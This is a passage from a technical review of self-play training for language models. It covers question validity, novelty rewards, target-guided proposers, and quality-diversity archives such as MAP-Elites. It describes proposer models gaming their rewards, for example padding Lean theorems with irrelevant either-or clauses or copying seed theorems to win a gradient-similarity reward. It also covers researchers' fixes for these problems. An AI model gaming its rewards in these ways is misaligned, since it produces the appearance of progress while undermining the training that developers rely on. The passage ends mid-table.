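With Python programs, accuracy started at about 14%. Under either reward, it rose to between 67% and 71% with the filter and fell below 1% without it. The experiments also covered a small artificial language whose programs cannot give ambiguous outputs. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for true outputs finished at 50% and 58%, close to the starting accuracy of 53%, while solvers rewarded for agreement fell to 38% and 18%. With the filter, agreement was a safe reward in both languages.

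R-Zero has no equivalent filter because it cannot run its questions as programs. Li, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol check samples of 200 questions from each round for missing conditions, contradictions and other flaws. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. R-Zero's difficulty filter made the problem worse, and only 27.6% of the questions in the round-five training set were valid. The filter uses conflicting answers as a sign of suitable difficulty, but ambiguous questions also produce conflicting answers. By round ten, the majority answer was correct for only 2% of valid questions.

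To test the effect of invalid questions, Li, Huang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one version. In the other, GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired them, keeping their subject and, as far as possible, their difficulty. The model averaged 46.5 after training on the flawed set and 49.9 after training on the repaired one. The untrained model scored 46.2, so the flawed questions canceled nearly all the benefit of training. However, a much stronger model made the repairs and may have improved the questions in other ways.

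R-Quest deals with both problems. Before self-play, its solver learns from examples labeled by GPT-5.6 Sol to reply "invalid" to flawed questions. During self-play, the proposer loses reward if more than half of the solver's replies reject its question. A fixed copy of the base model then compares each accepted question with eight others chosen at random from the same batch, and the question earns nothing if any of the eight poses the same kind of task. If a fraction f of the batch is of the same kind, the chance of passing is about (1 − f)^8, which is 43% when f is 10% and 6% when f is 30%, so common kinds of question lose most of their reward.

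Li, Huang and colleagues removed each kind of feedback in turn and trained for ten rounds. Their experiment comes closest to separating bad questions from repeated ones.

| Feedback to the proposer | Best score in five rounds | Course over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Validity and novelty | 51.6 | Rises to 51.9 in round ten |
| Validity only | 51.0 | Declines mildly, stays above the untrained model |
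| Novelty only | 50.3 | Collapses in the later rounds |
| Neither (R-Zero) | 49.1 | Falls to 34.6 |

Novelty feedback alone did not prevent the collapse, while validity feedback alone prevented most of it. R-Quest also kept improving without any memory of earlier rounds, so a memory is not always necessary. Comparing each question with 16 others instead of eight made the questions more varied but lowered the solver's scores throughout. The researchers suggest that the stricter rule also removed harder versions of familiar problems, which the solver still needed.

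Repetition still seems to matter when the answers are correct. Dineen and colleagues had GPT-5-mini solve the round-five questions from their 8-billion-parameter runs and kept only those where its answer matched the proposer's. They then trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on each of the two filtered sets, one from the masked proposer and one from the unmasked proposer. The model averaged 41.3 with the masked set and 38.2 with the unmasked set. Wrong answers cannot explain most of this gap. But the masked proposer's questions were also longer and contained more numbers, so the two sets differed in more than variety.

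R-Diverse is the main evidence that reducing repetition can prevent the decline, since it improved for five rounds while still relying on majority votes. But its solver kept answering about half of each round's questions correctly by GPT-4o's standard, so the quality of its questions may have held up too. Its success therefore doesn't show whether reduced repetition or sustained question quality mattered more.

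These experiments suggest that invalid questions and wrong answers cause most of the steep late decline, while repetition limits how much the solver can gain. Pu and colleagues found a similar limit in their stable runs, where learning leveled off because the proposer ran out of new problems. The two causes may also reinforce each other. If the proposer repeats a kind of problem that the solver usually gets wrong, each repetition rewards the same error.

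None of the experiments varies question repetition and wrong answers independently over several rounds. A direct test would compare four versions of the same training loop, combining repetitive or varied questions with majority-vote or verified answers. If the version with repetitive questions and verified answers still fell below the untrained model, repetition alone could explain a decline like R-Zero's. If its performance only leveled off, wrong answers would be the more likely cause.

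## Artificially complex problems and guidance toward target tasks

A proposer's problems can all take the same form even when each is valid and differs from earlier ones. If the reward depends only on difficulty, the proposer may find one trick that makes almost any problem harder, such as adding conditions, and use it everywhere. According to *Skill Self-Play* (2026), such rewards also often lead proposers to write ill-posed or unsolvable tasks, so its system rewards only tasks that pass a quality filter. But a well-formed task can still be hard for reasons unrelated to the skills developers want. Several systems therefore steer the proposer toward target tasks, problems that people chose in advance.

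Much of the evidence comes from Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. The check rules out one likely cause of R-Zero's decline, because the solver is never rewarded for a wrong proof. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) trained a proposer to write new Lean theorems and a solver to prove them, and used simple rules to filter out inelegant theorems. According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), the proposed theorems still tended to concentrate on particular topics, even though the starting theorems were diverse.

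A proposer can easily add useless difficulty in Lean with either-or statements. To prove "A or B or C", a solver needs to prove only one of the three parts. A proposer could start from the fact that the square of an even number is even, and write that for every even number n, either n² is even, or n is greater than 100, or n + 7 is prime. The old proof still establishes the first part, so the new theorem is true, but the solver may waste attempts on the other two.

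### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied this problem over unusually long training runs. They started with a public collection of grade school to undergraduate problems that software had translated into Lean. They removed theorems that existing models proved easily or whose negation a model could prove. They then drew 5,000 of the rest at random and removed those that GPT-5 mini judged unprovable, which left 3,323 target theorems.

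Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third role, the guide, which rates the proposer's work. All three roles start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that had already trained on Lean. Each round has four steps:

1. For every target that the solver has never proved, the proposer writes one simpler theorem that should help with it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
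3. The guide compares each new theorem with its target and rates it for relevance and clarity.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts. The proposer trains on a reward that combines difficulty with the guide's rating.

The difficulty score is 1 − s, where s is the solve rate. It is zero if every attempt fails or if the solve rate is among the highest 30% in the batch. The guide's score is

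guide score = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

Relevance runs from 0 to 5, and the complexity of the theorem's conclusion runs from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem includes premises that its proof doesn't need, and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, the guide score is 0. The system multiplies the difficulty score by the guide score to get the proposer's reward, then rescales the rewards in each batch to run from 0 to 1.

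Suppose the solver proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts, so its difficulty score is 0.75. If the guide gives it 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy, the guide score is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The reward before rescaling is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, out of a possible 7. Now suppose the proposer adds several unrelated alternatives and the solver succeeds in only one of eight attempts. The difficulty score rises to 0.875, but the reward falls to zero because the guide rates the complexity as 4.

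The formula penalizes clutter more than irrelevance. A theorem that is unrelated to its target but has a simple conclusion and no redundant premises can score 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, half of the maximum. Bailey and colleagues wrote the guide's instructions after watching a long test run and noting the flaws in its problems, so the instructions address kinds of clutter they had already seen and might not cover a new kind.

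The baseline was plain reinforcement learning, in which the solver practices only on the 3,323 targets. Based on a curve fitted to each run, the solver would eventually prove an estimated 67.1% of the targets with Self-Guided Self-Play, which was 7% higher than with the best version of plain reinforcement learning. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family proved in four attempts at each. That comparison favors the smaller model, which had trained on these theorems and had made more than a thousand attempts at each unsolved one.

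One run of plain reinforcement learning failed to prove 1,346 of the target theorems, and Self-Guided Self-Play proved almost 10% of those. Some of this advantage may come from how the comparison was set up. The theorems were chosen because that one run failed on them, so a second run of plain reinforcement learning would probably have proved some of them too. The self-play run also made about twice as many attempts, 8 million compared with 4 million.

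### Removing the guide and the targets

Bailey and colleagues then removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered.

| Version | Proposer sees unsolved targets | Guide | Proposer trains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Estimated final solve rate of 67.1% |
| No guide | Yes | No | Yes | Estimated final solve rate of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Better than plain reinforcement learning, worse than the version with no guide |
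| No targets | No | No | Yes | No better than plain reinforcement learning |

Without the guide, the share of the proposer's theorems with either-or conclusions rose above 80%, compared with under 10% of the targets, and its conclusions became nearly ten times as long as the targets'. With the guide, both measures stayed close to those of the targets.

The collapse did surprisingly little damage, with estimated final solve rates differing by only 1.6 percentage points. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve to random halves of the data, the estimate for the full system varied by about 1.1 points, and that figure leaves out variation between training runs. The full system stayed ahead throughout training, so the guide probably helped, but the size of its benefit is uncertain. The solve rate also can't show a decline like R-Zero's, because a target counts as solved permanently after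 one correct proof.

Showing the proposer the unsolved targets made a larger difference. In the version without targets, the proposer was told to write an interesting theorem from a random area of mathematics. It produced many theorems of suitable difficulty, but they didn't help the solver prove more targets. This version also lacked a guide, but the version that reached 65.5% lacked one too, so the missing guide can't explain the failure.

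The solver's success depended more on whether the problems led toward the targets than on how many were solvable. The version with no guide gave the solver far more solvable problems than the full system did, but the solver proved fewer targets. The targets also limit how far the proposer can narrow its range of problems, because each unsolved theorem gets exactly one new problem per round. The reward can change how the proposer writes these problems, but it can't concentrate them all on one target.

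Freezing the proposer is a simpler way to prevent collapse. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, also used a fixed model to write problems. But in Bailey and colleagues' experiment, the solver soon mastered most of the problems the frozen proposer could write. Fewer and fewer new problems were suitable for training, so the solver had little left to train on besides the original targets.

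Some evidence also suggests that the problems served as stepping stones. Bailey and colleagues looked at the last 300 targets that the solver proved, and found that it trained more often on problems written for a target as it got closer to first proving that target. But the proposer was also getting better at writing problems of suitable difficulty in general, which could produce the same pattern. Checking whether the trend was weaker for targets that the solver never proved would help separate the two explanations.

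### When the solver stops varying its answers

The proposer can also stop learning if the solver starts writing nearly the same proof on every attempt. The proposer is rewarded only when some of the solver's eight attempts at a theorem succeed and others fail, and nearly identical attempts usually all succeed or all fail.

This happened when Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, an algorithm that compares attempts within a group much as GRPO does. The entropy of the solver's output fell quickly and most solve rates moved to zero or one, which left the proposer with almost nothing to learn from. The estimated final solve rate was essentially the same as for CISPO without a proposer.

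Training only on correct proofs of harder theorems avoided the problem, and the solver's entropy stayed stable. Bailey and colleagues suggest that CISPO could also work with a bonus for varied output or a KL penalty. A developer who sees a proposer stop improving should therefore check how varied the solver's output is before changing the proposer's reward.

### Stepping stones toward unsolved code problems

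*GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar et al., 2026) uses target problems to guide the generation of programming tasks. The targets are 146 of 601 contest problems, selected because Qwen2.5-Coder-7B could not solve them in 100 attempts, either before or after ordinary reinforcement learning. The proposer reads a target and writes an easier version, which the system accepts if the solver succeeds on 30% to 70% of its attempts. The proposer then writes a harder version of the easier problem, with an accepted solve rate of 10% to 50%. It doesn't see the target during this second step, so it can't copy the target's surface features.

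Across three training runs, the solver solved 11 of the 146 targets at least once. The published Absolute Zero model, which started from the same base model but had no targets, solved none. However, the solver often failed at one point in training on a problem it had solved at the previous one. On newer contest problems, the solver found a correct answer within 20 attempts 33.7% of the time, compared with 31.2% for Absolute Zero and 33.1% for a model trained directly on the real problems. Ordinary training on the collection that supplied the targets therefore gave most of the same benefit over Absolute Zero. Combining the two methods gave 34.5%.

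In one example from the paper, the stepping stones leave out the main complication of the target problem. In the target problem, a person in iron armor moves around a grid that contains magnets and can't leave any square next to one. The task is to find the largest number of squares the person can reach from a single starting square. In the proposer's easier version, the task is to find the largest connected group of open squares in a maze. The harder version adds diagonal connections and more complex walls. Neither version includes squares that the person can enter but not leave.

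Jana and colleagues acknowledge that their proposer often borrowed a problem's setting instead of its underlying idea, and often made problems harder just by adding constraints. Their system checks whether new problems are too similar to earlier ones, but not whether they lead toward the target. They suggest using a judging model to check this, much as Self-Guided Self-Play does.

### Rewarding tasks for what they would teach

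A guide judges a problem by reading it. A more direct approach is to train a copy of the solver on new problems and measure how much the copy improves on the target tasks. The SOAR system in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (2026) rewards its proposer for this improvement, but every reward requires extra training and testing.

*CompassPlay* (2026) instead estimates the improvement by comparing gradients, the same parameter changes that G-Vendi uses to measure diversity. One gradient comes from a verified solution to the proposed task. The other comes from solutions to reference tasks that represent the desired skills. The proposer's reward is the cosine similarity of the two:

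reward = (task gradient · reference gradient) ÷ (length of task gradient × length of reference gradient)

The dot product in the numerator approximates the improvement, and dividing by the lengths prevents a task from scoring well just because its gradient is large. For example, in a model with two parameters and a reference gradient of (1, 0), a task with gradient (2, 0) has a dot product of 2 and a cosine of 1. A task with gradient (3, 4) has a larger dot product, 3, but a cosine of only 0.6, because most of its effect is on the other parameter. Two tasks with the same solve rate can therefore get very different rewards.

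The first experiment added this reward to Absolute Zero. The proposer wrote only programming tasks and never saw the 32 mathematics problems used as the reference. Average accuracy over three runs was 58.4% on code and 50.4% on mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% for Absolute Zero's usual reward. The mathematics result is less certain because the standard deviation across the three *CompassPlay* runs was 2.9 points, about as large as the gain. The reward explicitly favored tasks that should help with mathematics, although the paper describes mathematics as outside the training domain.

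Extra computing also accounts for some of the gain. A full run took 95 GPU-hours with the gradient reward and 71 with the usual one. When both had used about 69 GPU-hours, the gradient reward led by only 1.0 point on code and 0.7 on mathematics. It still needed much less compute than SOAR, which took 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps, compared with 95 for 200 steps of *CompassPlay*. *CompassPlay* had to rebuild SOAR with several changes and ran it only once, so the test is better evidence of how much compute SOAR needs than of how well it can work.

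### Copying the reference

The second experiment used the same 3,323 Lean theorems as Self-Guided Self-Play, but the proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved, called the seed, and had to write a related one. The gradient of the seed's own proof served as the reference, so the proposer could get a high reward by repeating the seed. Nearly identical theorems with similar proofs have nearly identical gradients.

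By round 75, 96% of the theorems eligible for a reward were near-copies of their seeds, defined as having a Jaccard similarity to the seed above 0.8. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct tokens two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. At round 39, 77.5% of the eligible theorems were identical to their seeds except for names and spacing. Under a reward for difficulty alone, near-copies fell below 1% by round 40, so the copying came from the gradient reward and not simply from showing the proposer a seed.

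Self-Guided Self-Play gives little reason to copy, because its proposer sees theorems that the solver has not yet proved. The solver will usually fail on an exact copy too, which gives the proposer no reward. *CompassPlay* instead multiplies its reward by a novelty factor:

reward = cosine similarity × (1 − Jaccard similarity to the seed)

A renamed copy with a cosine of 0.95 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.9 has its reward reduced to 0.095. A new theorem with a cosine of 0.4 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.5 gets 0.2. With this factor, near-copies stayed below 0.5% from round 60 to round 150. Unlike the penalties on resemblance to past prompts, the factor compares a theorem only with its own seed, so it doesn't discourage the proposer from turning many different seeds into the same kind of theorem.

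With the novelty factor, the solver proved as many targets in 93 rounds as it did with the difficulty reward in 150, and used 40% fewer GPU-hours. But the final difference was small, with 2,031 targets proved compared with 2,010. Each method had only one run in Lean, so the difference of 21 could easily be due to chance.

The table shows the average lead over the difficulty reward between rounds 15 and 115.

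| Reward | Near-copies at round 115 | Average lead in targets proved |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity only | 71% | +3.1 |
| Novelty only | 0% | −7.9 |
| Both | 0% | +13.6 |

The first row is a reason for caution about the whole comparison, because a proposer that mostly copied theorems the solver had already proved did at least as well as one that wrote new theorems of suitable difficulty. Either the new theorems were not much use, or the number of targets proved is too insensitive to show their value. The novelty-only result fits the evidence from Self-Guided Self-Play that new problems don't help much unless they are also relevant.

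### A quality score without targets

Everyday requests have no proof checker and often no list of targets. Kuba and colleagues added a quality score to stabilize self-play on such requests. A fixed copy of the starting model gives each prompt-response pair up to seven points, two for qualities of the prompt, such as being clear and specific, and five for qualities of the response, such as being useful. The system adds this score to the solver's reward and adds each prompt's average score to the proposer's. The proposer therefore loses some of the reward for a difficult prompt if no response can satisfy it.

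When training began from the original model, removing the quality score lowered the win rate by only half a point. The score mattered more when self-play followed ordinary reinforcement learning. The model started that stage with a win rate of 40.9%, which rose to 43.1% with the score and fell to 40.0% without it.

The proposer can't learn from a quality score alone which tasks are missing. Even with the score, performance fell on Koala, a set of requests like those people send to chatbots. Kuba and colleagues think the likely cause is that self-play favored orderly, structured prompts, and they call for more diverse ones. Their examples also suggest that the prompts drifted toward artificial difficulty. After 500 training steps, one prompt was a question about how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ. After 1,500, another was a request for a new programming language that combined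 Python and Haskell and fit in under 1,000 characters.

### A graph of theorems

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, model mathematically how self-play can grow without becoming diverse. They represent theorems as points in a graph, with a line joining two theorems if every solver of a given type has nearly the same success rate on both. The proposer starts from a theorem the solver has learned and moves along a random line to a neighbor. The solver can prove most of these neighbors often enough to learn from them, so its knowledge spreads through the graph.

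Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems the solver can prove grows exponentially if the graph is infinite and well connected. A graph is well connected if, for any finite group of theorems, a large enough share of the group's lines lead out of it. If the graph is poorly connected, the solver may learn many theorems in one cluster, such as ever longer arithmetic problems, and rarely reach another.

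Chen and Li measure the diversity of a solver's knowledge by counting the theorems within a few steps of those it can prove. For example, suppose a graph has six theorems, where lines join A, B and C to one another, D, E and F to one another, and C to D. A solver that can prove A and B has only A, B and C within one step, while a solver that can prove A and F has all six, even though both can prove two theorems.

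They also define a measure for the proposer's output:

diversity = 1 ÷ Σ [q(x)² ÷ π(x)]

The probability q(x) is the chance of ending at x after a fixed number of random steps from a random theorem in the training set. π(x) is the share of time that an endless random walk would spend at x, which is proportional to the number of lines that meet there. The measure reaches its maximum of 1 when q and π are the same. The table gives the values for one step.

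| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π(x) | 2/14 | 2/14 | 3/14 | 3/14 | 2/14 | 2/14 |
| q(x), starting from A or B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| q(x), starting from A or F | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

A training set of A and B has a diversity of 0.49, while a set of A and F has a diversity of 0.69. Chen and Li prove that if the solver learns its training set well, high diversity guarantees a minimum number of theorems within its reach.

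Their improved proposer looks ahead and chooses the probabilities of the neighboring theorems to maximize this measure. From C, an ordinary random step goes to A, B or D with equal probability, so it crosses to the other cluster 33% of the time. Looking one step ahead raises that chance to about 49%.

The advantage is much greater in large clusters. Suppose each cluster has 100 theorems, and each theorem has a line to the other 99 and to one theorem in each of three other clusters. An ordinary random step leaves the cluster about 3% of the time, while the improved proposer leaves it about 75%. Chen and Li prove this only for highly regular graphs of this kind.

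The theory comes without experiments and makes strong assumptions. The proposer must be able to list every neighbor of a theorem. The lines depend on what a whole class of solvers finds similar, so the proposer doesn't adapt to the particular solver being trained. The measure also doesn't account for importance. Since π(x) depends on the number of lines, a huge cluster of trivial variations would get more of the training set than a small cluster of important theorems.

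### The limits of a fixed target set

A target set provides that notion of importance, but only for the tasks it includes. Bailey and colleagues measured success on the same theorems that guided the proposer, so their main results don't show whether the solver also improved on mathematics outside the set. In *CompassPlay*, a skill directly influences the reward only if at least one of the 32 reference problems requires it.

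The proposer's problems also change as the solver reaches more of the targets. In Self-Guided Self-Play, a theorem stops receiving related problems after its first correct proof, even if the solver would fail on most further attempts. A false theorem that passed the filters would receive a new problem in every round. As the solver proves more of the set, such theorems would take up a growing share of the proposer's work. Jana and colleagues also kept their targets fixed, and they leave open how to replace those the solver has reached.

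Documents and human examples can anchor the proposer to a wider range of subjects, but someone still has to choose them. Targets for conduct, such as admitting ignorance, would also need a new way to score responses, since proof checkers and program test cases can't judge conduct.

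## Novelty search and archives of diverse training problems

Target tasks can't steer a proposer toward useful problems that nobody thought to include among them. Researchers in open-endedness, the study of systems that keep producing new and varied things, worked on this difficulty long before language models could write problems. Their two main algorithms are novelty search, which rewards whatever differs most from what came before, and MAP-Elites, which keeps the best example of each kind. Later systems such as POET and AC/DC change the tasks and the learners together.

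Both algorithms come from evolutionary computation, in which a program copies existing candidates with small changes (mutations), tests the copies, and keeps some as parents for further copies.

### Rewarding novelty alone

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that rewarding progress toward a goal can prevent a search from reaching it. Suppose a program evolves robots to escape a maze and favors those that finish close to the exit. A robot stuck in a dead end next to the exit then scores well, even though the correct route may first lead away from the exit. Lehman and Stanley call such problems deceptive.

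Novelty search ignores the exit. It describes each robot by its behavior, here the place where the robot stops, and scores it by how far that place is from those that other robots have reached:

novelty(x) = (1 ÷ k) × Σ distance(x, i-th nearest neighbor of x), for i from 1 to k

The neighbors come from the current population and from an archive of earlier robots that were highly novel when they appeared. If k is 3 and the nearest neighbors are at distances of 2, 3 and 7, the novelty is the average, 4. A robot that stops in a crowded corner scores close to zero. The archive discourages the search from returning to places it has already explored.

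Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer the robots through two mazes. They ran the same evolutionary algorithm 40 times with each of three selection rules.

| Selection rule | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Random | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

In the medium maze, novelty search also needed about a third as many trials as the search for the exit (18,274 compared with 56,334). In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the exit worked no better than selecting at random.

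The walls help explain why novelty search worked. Once robots have stopped in all the easy places, a robot can earn a high score only by getting around the next wall, which requires better navigation. Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing two outer walls, so robots could wander into the empty space outside, where walking in a slightly different direction was enough to be novel and didn't help them learn to navigate mazes. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for the search for the exit.

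Mouret and Clune, who later developed MAP-Elites, also note that novelty search works poorly in very large behavior spaces. The difficulty comes from endless ways to be different that require no new skill, and the number of features in the description may not be the main problem. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 positions along its path instead of one, novelty search still solved the enclosed maze without a significant loss of speed.

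Training prompts have this problem too. A proposer can always invent another name, setting or irrelevant detail, and each makes the prompt new by some measure. An unlimited number of these trivial variations can pass validity checks and difficulty filters. This is a good reason to combine novelty with other rewards, as R-Diverse does by subtracting its memory penalty from a reward for difficulty.

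### Keeping the best of each kind

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, take a different approach to variety. The user of MAP-Elites chooses a measure of quality and a few features, then divides the range of each feature to form a grid. For robots, quality could be speed and the features could be height and weight. The algorithm then looks for the fastest tall, heavy robot, the fastest short, light robot, and so on:

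1. The program generates some random candidates and places each in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in one cell, it keeps the best.
2. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a mutated copy of the candidate there.
3. It measures the copy's quality and features.
4. If the matching cell is empty or has a worse occupant, the copy takes the place. Otherwise the program discards the copy.
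5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it reaches a set limit.

Suppose the candidates are training problems, the grid sorts them by subject and number of steps, and quality is learnability. The program mutates a geometry problem and gets another three-step geometry problem. The solver answers the new problem correctly 60% of the time, so its learnability is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The solver answers the problem already in that cell correctly 90% of the time, so that problem's learnability is only 0.09, and the new problem replaces it.

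A second mutation produces a five-step statistics problem with a solve rate of 95%. Its learnability is only about 0.05, but the program keeps it because its cell was empty. Later mutations can turn it into a harder statistics problem.

This rule keeps one kind of task from crowding out the others just because its reward is slightly higher. In MAP-Elites, even an excellent geometry problem can never displace a statistics problem. The program also chooses parents evenly among the occupied cells, so rare kinds of problem have as many chances to develop as common ones.

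Variety can also improve the best result. In one of their first experiments, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks to recognize patterns and sorted them into a 512-by-512 grid by two features of their wiring. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites filled more cells than random sampling, a standard evolutionary algorithm, or a form of novelty search that also compares neighbors' performance. Its best network also outperformed the best from the standard algorithm, which selected only for performance. When they traced the ancestors of four good networks, the lineages often passed through distant parts of the grid, so networks of one kind had evolved into good networks of another. Mouret and Clune described these results as preliminary and planned to repeat the experiments.

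### Scoring an archive

Researchers usually evaluate an archive with two numbers:

archive coverage = filled cells ÷ cells that can be filled

quality-diversity score = sum of the best quality found in each cell

If an archive has four cells that can all be filled, and three of them hold problems with learnabilities of 0.25, 0.24 and 0.09, its coverage is 75% and its quality-diversity score is 0.58. Adding the statistics problem to the empty cell raises coverage to 100% and the score to 0.63.

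The quality-diversity score alone can hide gaps. Four cells at 0.12 each have the same total, 0.48, as two cells at 0.24 and two empty ones. Coverage is also hard to judge, because we may not know which cells can be filled. Some combinations of height and weight are physically impossible for a robot, and some combinations of mathematical skills may never occur in a sensible problem.

High coverage is also weak evidence of quality. In *Diverse Prompts*, Santos, Julia and Nascimento (2025) used MAP-Elites to vary how a prompt presents a task. In their main analysis, they sorted prompts by the number of worked examples in each prompt and the number of reasoning steps it requested, and they measured quality as a model's accuracy on 50 questions. On a logical deduction task, prompts filled 84% to 100% of the archives' cells, depending on the model, but only 20% of the cells held a prompt with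 an accuracy above 55%. None of the good prompts contained worked examples.

On the six other tasks, a larger share of cells held prompts that scored above 55%. But questions in those tasks had only two possible answers, compared with three for logical deduction. A model that guessed between two equally likely answers would exceed 55% on 50 questions about 24% of the time, so some of these cells may hold prompts that passed 55% by chance.

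### Language models as mutators and judges

Random changes work well for lists of numbers but usually turn text into nonsense. Writing a program that measures whether a story is a romance or a tragedy is also hard. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) used language models both to change the text and to assess qualities such as genre. They built on earlier research that used a model to propose changes to computer programs.

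To create a mutation, their system puts a few existing texts into a prompt and has a model continue with another example. It then asks a second model whether the result is a good text on the requested topic, and uses the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the quality score. The features come from similar questions, such as one where the relative probabilities of two labels place a story on a scale from romance to horror.

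These probabilities don't change evenly with the character of the text, so cells of equal width wouldn't match equal differences between stories. Bradley and colleagues made the cells narrower toward the ends of each scale, which matched human impressions better. The coverage of such an archive therefore depends on how the judging model assigns probabilities and where the researchers draw the boundaries.

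Bradley and colleagues tested the method on opinions about eating vegetables, stories about a spy and a politician, and poems. For the opinions and stories, they ran each method five times for 2,000 steps. The archive method achieved higher quality-diversity scores than four simpler methods, including one that kept only the 100 best texts and used them as examples. The model that guided the search also produced those scores, which favors the archive method. They therefore had people rate a selection of the texts, and they report that the people and the model agreed reasonably well.

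Unlike stories, training problems need correct answers. When a model changes a problem, it may make the stored answer wrong or the question ambiguous.

### Diversity in a fixed training set

In *SPARQ*, Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025) used an archive to generate mathematics problems in advance. They started with 7,500 training problems from MATH. Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, wrote altered problems with answers, and a 9-billion-parameter model from the same family attempted each problem 16 times. A problem's quality was one minus the solve rate, or zero if the solve rate was below 0.1 or above 0.9.

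Another model labeled each problem with up to three of the 100 most common skills in the original set. Each combination of skills formed a cell, which could hold several problems. To pick the next problem to mutate, the system chose a cell at random and then a problem within it. After up to about 320,000 mutations, the researchers fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions. They ran this cycle only once, so the problems did not adapt to the improved model.

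They compared the archive with plain generation, which altered only randomly chosen problems from the original set.

| | Plain generation | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Skill combinations found in 100,000 problems | about 4,250 | about 5,000 |
| Skill combinations in the resulting training set | about 2,000 | about 3,000 |
| Final accuracy on MATH | 47% | 44% |

Both methods improved on the 38% achieved by a model trained only on the original problems, but the more varied set helped less. Plain generation also did better on AIME problems, which differ more from the training set. It raised the share that the model solved at least once in 96 attempts from 20% to 25%.

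The archive still reached only about 3% of its grid, or 5,000 of the 166,750 ways to choose one, two or three skills from 100. Many of the other combinations may make no sense as problems, so it could have reached a much higher share of the useful ones.

Havrilla and colleagues suggest two reasons for the archive's weaker results. First, its quality score favored hard problems, and a check with a stronger model found that harder problems were more often invalid. A problem with a wrong stored answer can look hard, enter the archive and become the parent of more flawed problems. Second, the archive yielded fewer usable problems from the same number of mutations. Flawed parents are probably not the whole explanation, because a version that balanced the skill combinations but mutated only the original problems also failed to beat plain generation.

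Diversity was more useful for choosing among finished problems. The researchers used several methods to select training sets of equal size from about 150,000 usable problems produced by plain generation. With random selection, the model solved 19% of AIME problems within 96 attempts. Selecting for the widest range of skills raised this to 25%, though the advantage became clear only when the model had at least 16 attempts. On MATH, selecting harder problems helped more than selecting varied ones.

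Selecting for both difficulty and variety worked best on MATH and AIME at nearly every dataset size. With about 32,000 examples, this method reached 45.5% on MATH, close to the 47% reached with the full set of about 500,000 examples from plain generation. The AIME results are less certain because the competition has so few problems.

The main experiments also used a larger model to write the problems than to solve them. When the 9-billion-parameter model wrote its own problems, it improved by 20% relative to its starting accuracy, but that experiment used plain generation. SPARQ therefore does not show how well an archive works when the model being trained writes the problems that fill it.

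### Evolving the problems during training

In *DéjàQ*, Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026) had one model fill an archive and train on it at the same time. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The first problems came from GSM-Symbolic, a collection of templates for grade-school word problems in which the names and numbers can change.

DéjàQ scores each problem by learnability, estimated from K attempts:

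estimated learnability = K ÷ (K − 1) × p̂ × (1 − p̂)

Here p̂ is the share of correct attempts. Without the first factor, small samples would give values that are too low on average. With six correct answers in ten attempts, the estimate is 10/9 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 0.27.

The system looks for a kind of problem with low scores, picks a high-scoring parent problem, and has the model rewrite it as that kind. At the same time, the model trains with GRPO on problems from the archive, mostly recent ones with high learnability. Stored scores gradually shrink, and the system updates a problem's score whenever that problem appears in training, so problems the solver has mastered lose their advantage over new ones. This could not happen in SPARQ, which ran only one cycle.

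The model makes three types of change. Röpke and colleagues illustrate them with a problem about fog that takes 256 minutes to cover every 9 miles of a city 72 miles across. The fog covers the whole city in 256 × 72 ÷ 9 = 2,048 minutes.

- A setting change gives the problem a new story but keeps the calculation. The fog moves across an experimental field instead of a city, and the answer is still 2,048. This step adapts Rainbow Teaming, which fills an archive with prompts that test a model's safety.
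- A distractor adds a sentence that doesn't affect the answer, such as one about fog creeping over the rooftops.
- A symbolic change alters the calculation, and the model works out a new answer. In the example, the fog now starts at 64 miles per 256 minutes and slows to half that speed by the far side of the city.

A word-overlap filter rejects rewrites that are too close to their parents. The system also prefers parents that have gone through fewer changes, and it regularly puts original problems back into the archive so that errors do not build up.

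The table gives accuracy on the standard GSM-Symbolic test, its hardest variant, and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Training | Standard test | Hardest variant | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0 ± 0.9 | 62.6 ± 1.9 | 68.0 ± 4.1 |
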